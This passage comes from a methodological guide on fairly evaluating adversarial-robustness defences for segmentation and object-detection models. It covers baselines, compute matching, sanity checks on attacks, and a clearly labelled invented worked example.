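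Reporting only the 60.7-point difference would be accurate but misleading, because the baseline had too little training to work at all. The other two comparisons are both useful. PIR-AT gives a better model for the same amount of training, but on this dataset it mainly saves time, because training longer from an ordinary backbone reaches the same robustness.

In detection, by contrast, Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN from an ordinary backbone for several times as long, but its score under attack levelled off well below that of a model that started from a robust backbone. The two studies differ in task, architecture and budget, so it's unclear why extra training closed the gap in only one of them. A paper on a new defence should include a baseline with much longer training to test whether that closes the gap.

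An equal-compute comparison also depends on whether pre-training counts. Croce and colleagues leave it out because the robust backbones are free to download. Pre-training the backbone for their larger UPerNet took 50 epochs on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images, and the two attack steps per image added about 128 million passes through the network. This saves 250 epochs of training with five attack steps per image on 8,498 PASCAL VOC images, or about 13 million passes, on images with four to five times as many pixels. By this rough estimate, robust pre-training uses more than twice the compute it saves on one model, and reduces total compute only if several models share the backbone.

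Architecture can matter more than any of this. With five steps and 50 epochs, UPerNet with an ordinary initialisation scores 28.2 at 8/255, while Croce and colleagues' PSPNet scores only 11.2 even with PIR-AT. A new defence for UPerNet therefore needs a UPerNet baseline, because beating published PSPNet scores doesn't show that the defence works.

### Which baselines to include

**The undefended model** shows whether the attack works. Li and colleagues used it to check an earlier paper on panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and also separates individual objects. The earlier paper's attack reduced an undefended model's panoptic quality to 12.3, while Li and colleagues' attack reduced it to 1.5. The earlier paper's defended model scored 15.9 under the weaker attack, only 3.6 points above the undefended one. Its weights aren't public, so other researchers can't easily test it against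 a stronger attack.

**Plain adversarial training** with the same backbone is the most important baseline for any defence that involves training. The MTD and CWAT results show that little of a published improvement may remain once this baseline is included.

**The same backbone without the defence** shows how much robustness the backbone provides by itself. This model gets the same fine-tuning as the defended one, but on clean images. Clean fine-tuning alone can raise the score. When Winter and colleagues tested YOLOv3 against weak EBAD perturbations, clean fine-tuning produced more than half the gain from fine-tuning on EBAD images, although the tests may have reused perturbations computed on the original detector.

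Random noise with the same budget as the attack helps separate the effect of the perturbation's pattern from that of its size. The noise should randomly move each colour value up or down by the full budget ε, because an attack usually pushes most values to that limit. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has an ℓ2 norm only about 58% as large as full-budget noise, so using it as the baseline exaggerates how much the attack's pattern matters. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* includes Gaussian noise among its corruptions, but at standard severity levels that don't match the attack budget.

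A simple input filter, such as JPEG compression or a slight blur, is a useful comparison for any defence that processes the image. If a large purification network does no better than JPEG, its extra computation is hard to justify. The filter and the proposed defence each need their own adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues note that two published denoising defences for segmentation were tested only against attacks with limited budgets, and that similar defences for classifiers had already failed under stronger tests.

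### When the clean scores differ

A defended model that beats its baseline both on clean images and under attack is better, even if its drop is larger. The comparison is harder when the model gains on one score and loses on the other. Most forms of adversarial training have a setting that trades clean performance against robustness, so the baseline can be run at several values of that setting to see whether the new defence beats the curve through those results.

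Li and colleagues' results for "free" adversarial training provide such a curve. This method repeats each batch of images m times. At each repeat, a single gradient computation updates both the perturbation and the model, so training costs about as much as ordinary training. For Faster R-CNN with the robust backbone on PASCAL VOC, the AP50 scores are:

| Repeats per batch | Clean | Classification attack |
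|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.7 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| 6 | 64.7 | 31.1 |

A hypothetical new defence scores 73 on clean images and 29 under attack. A straight line between the baseline's results at m = 2 and m = 4 gives a robust score of about 28.6 at a clean score of 73, so the defence improves on the baseline's estimated trade-off by only about 0.4 points. Training the baseline with m = 3 would show whether the straight line is a good estimate. A paper could still present the defence as an attractive compromise by comparing it only with the baseline at m = 4, against which it gains 3.3 points on clean images and loses 3.2 under attack.

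The baseline at m = 6 is worse than the one at m = 4 on both scores, so it would be an unfair choice. Longer training can also lower a detector's score under attack. When Li and colleagues doubled the training length of their best detector, its clean AP50 rose from 69.7 to 70.1, but its score under the classification attack fell from 32.2 to 31.2.

### Sanity checks on the attack

A good baseline is of little use if the attack fails on one of the models. Four checks catch many such failures.

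**More attack steps must not raise the score.** In Croce and colleagues' tests, scores under SEA fell substantially between 50 and 300 steps per loss and then levelled off, which is the pattern to look for. A small rise can be harmless if the attack adapts its schedule to the number of steps, since a 500-step run does not then simply continue a 300-step run. A clear rise means the attack is faulty. This check should use several step sizes, because a bad step size can make every run fail in the same way, as it did with RobustDet.

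**A very large budget must bring the score near zero.** At a budget of 127.5/255, the attacker can turn every pixel of any image the same mid-grey, since no colour value is further than 127.5 from the middle of the scale. All images of the same size are then identical, so the model can do no better than a predictor that ignores its input. Its mIoU on PASCAL VOC should be around 3.5 or lower, and a detector's mAP should be close to zero. If the attack at this budget leaves a higher score than plain grey images do, it has missed a stronger perturbation that needs no optimisation.

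A white-box attack on the defended model should do more damage than a transfer attack. The plain adversarially trained baseline is the most useful source of transferred perturbations because it resembles the defended model. If those perturbations do more damage than the white-box attack, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

**The attack must beat random noise.** Generating noise requires no knowledge of the model, so an attack that does no better isn't using the gradient effectively.

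If a model fails any of these checks, its robust score is too high, and the attack needs fixing before the model can be fairly compared with others. Passing them all is less conclusive, because a better attack may still exist.

### An invented example

The following tables use invented numbers for an invented defence, "Defence X", which adds a term to a detector's training loss. The detector is Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, and the score is COCO mAP on all 5,000 validation images, resized so that the shorter side has 800 pixels.

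The attack settings belong next to the results. Here the attack is PGD with 100 steps, run with step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10. Its four versions target the class scores, the combined loss, objectness, and the creation of false objects. The robust score is the lowest mAP any version reaches over the whole test set. The budget applies to the final image after rounding to whole colour values. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* includes the norm, the budget and the number of steps in the name of its reliability measure.

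Each adversarial training method had 12 trial settings. Defence X makes each epoch take 15% longer, so plain adversarial training ran for 15% more epochs to match the total training time.

| Model | Clean | Noise, 4/255 | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Absolute drop at 4/255 | Relative drop at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 40.0 | 39.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 100% |
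| Undefended with JPEG filter | 38.2 | 37.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 99.7% |
| Robust backbone, clean training | 37.5 | 37.1 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 36.3 | 96.8% |
| Ordinary backbone, plain adversarial training | 24.5 | 24.3 | 16.4 | 10.4 | 2.8 | 14.1 | 57.6% |
| Robust backbone, plain adversarial training | 30.0 | 29.8 | 22.1 | 14.6 | 4.6 | 15.4 | 51.3% |
| Robust backbone, Defence X | 31.4 | 31.2 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 4.5 | 16.2 | 51.6% |

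The undefended detector's mAP falls to zero under attack at 4/255 but drops only 0.8 points under random noise of the same size, so the attack works and the damage comes from the pattern of the perturbation. The JPEG filter lowers mAP on clean images by 1.8 points and provides almost no protection against an attack adapted to it.

The detector with the robust backbone and clean training keeps 7.0 points at 2/255 but only 1.2 at 4/255, so the detector needs adversarial training as well as a robust backbone.

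Plain adversarial training from an ordinary backbone scores 10.4 at 4/255. A paper that compared Defence X only with this model would report a gain of 4.8 points. The matched baseline, which uses the robust backbone, scores 14.6, so 4.2 of those points come from the backbone and 0.6 from Defence X.

Defence X scores higher than the matched baseline on clean images and at 4/255, but it has a larger absolute drop and a slightly larger relative drop. A table with only the drops would wrongly rank the baseline above Defence X. At 8/255, Defence X has no advantage.

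A second table compares these two models in more detail. All attacks use a budget of 4/255. The intervals come from resampling the test images, with the same draw for both models:

| COCO mAP | Plain adversarial training | Defence X | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30.0 | 31.4 | +1.4 (0.9 to 1.9) |
| Attack on class scores | 14.6 | 16.9 | +2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) |
| Attack on the combined loss | 15.3 | 17.4 | +2.1 (1.6 to 2.6) |
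| Attack on objectness | 17.8 | 18.8 | +1.0 (0.5 to 1.5) |
| Attack that creates false objects | 16.2 | 15.2 | −1.0 (−1.5 to −0.5) |
| Transfer attack from the other model | 21.5 | 22.3 | +0.8 (0.3 to 1.3) |
| Lowest of all attacks | 14.6 | 15.2 | +0.6 (0.1 to 1.1) |
| Small objects, attack on class scores | 5.6 | 5.5 | −0.1 (−0.7 to 0.5) |
| Large objects, attack on class scores | 22.0 | 25.6 | +3.6 (2.7 to 4.5) |
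| Clean, three training runs | 30.0, 30.1, 29.8 | 31.4, 31.2, 31.5 | +1.4 on average |
| Lowest of all attacks, three training runs | 14.6, 14.9, 14.2 | 15.2, 14.5, 14.9 | +0.3 on average |

Defence X leads the baseline by 2.3 points under the attack on class scores. But it is weaker than the baseline under the attack that creates false objects, and an attacker would choose that one, so its lead falls to 0.6 points when each model faces its own worst attack. The transfer attacks do less damage than any of the white-box attacks, as expected.

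The size rows use the same attack for both models, so a change of attack can't explain the difference. Defence X helps only with large objects. Li and colleagues' real results on COCO show a milder version of this pattern. Under the classification attack, replacing an ordinary backbone with a robust one and using their recipe raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 15.5 to 22.2 for large objects but only from 4.1 to 5.6 for small ones. An evaluation of a defence meant for distant pedestrians would need to report AP for small objects separately, because overall mAP could rise even if AP for small objects didn't.

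The interval for the lowest score, 0.1 to 1.1, excludes zero, but it accounts only for the choice of test images. Retraining the same method changes the score by up to 0.7 points (bottom row). On this score, the two sets of three runs overlap, so the gain in robustness could be due to chance in training, whereas the clean scores don't overlap. These results support the claim that Defence X raises clean mAP by about 1.4 points without a measurable loss of robustness at 4/255, but not the claim that it makes the detector more robust.
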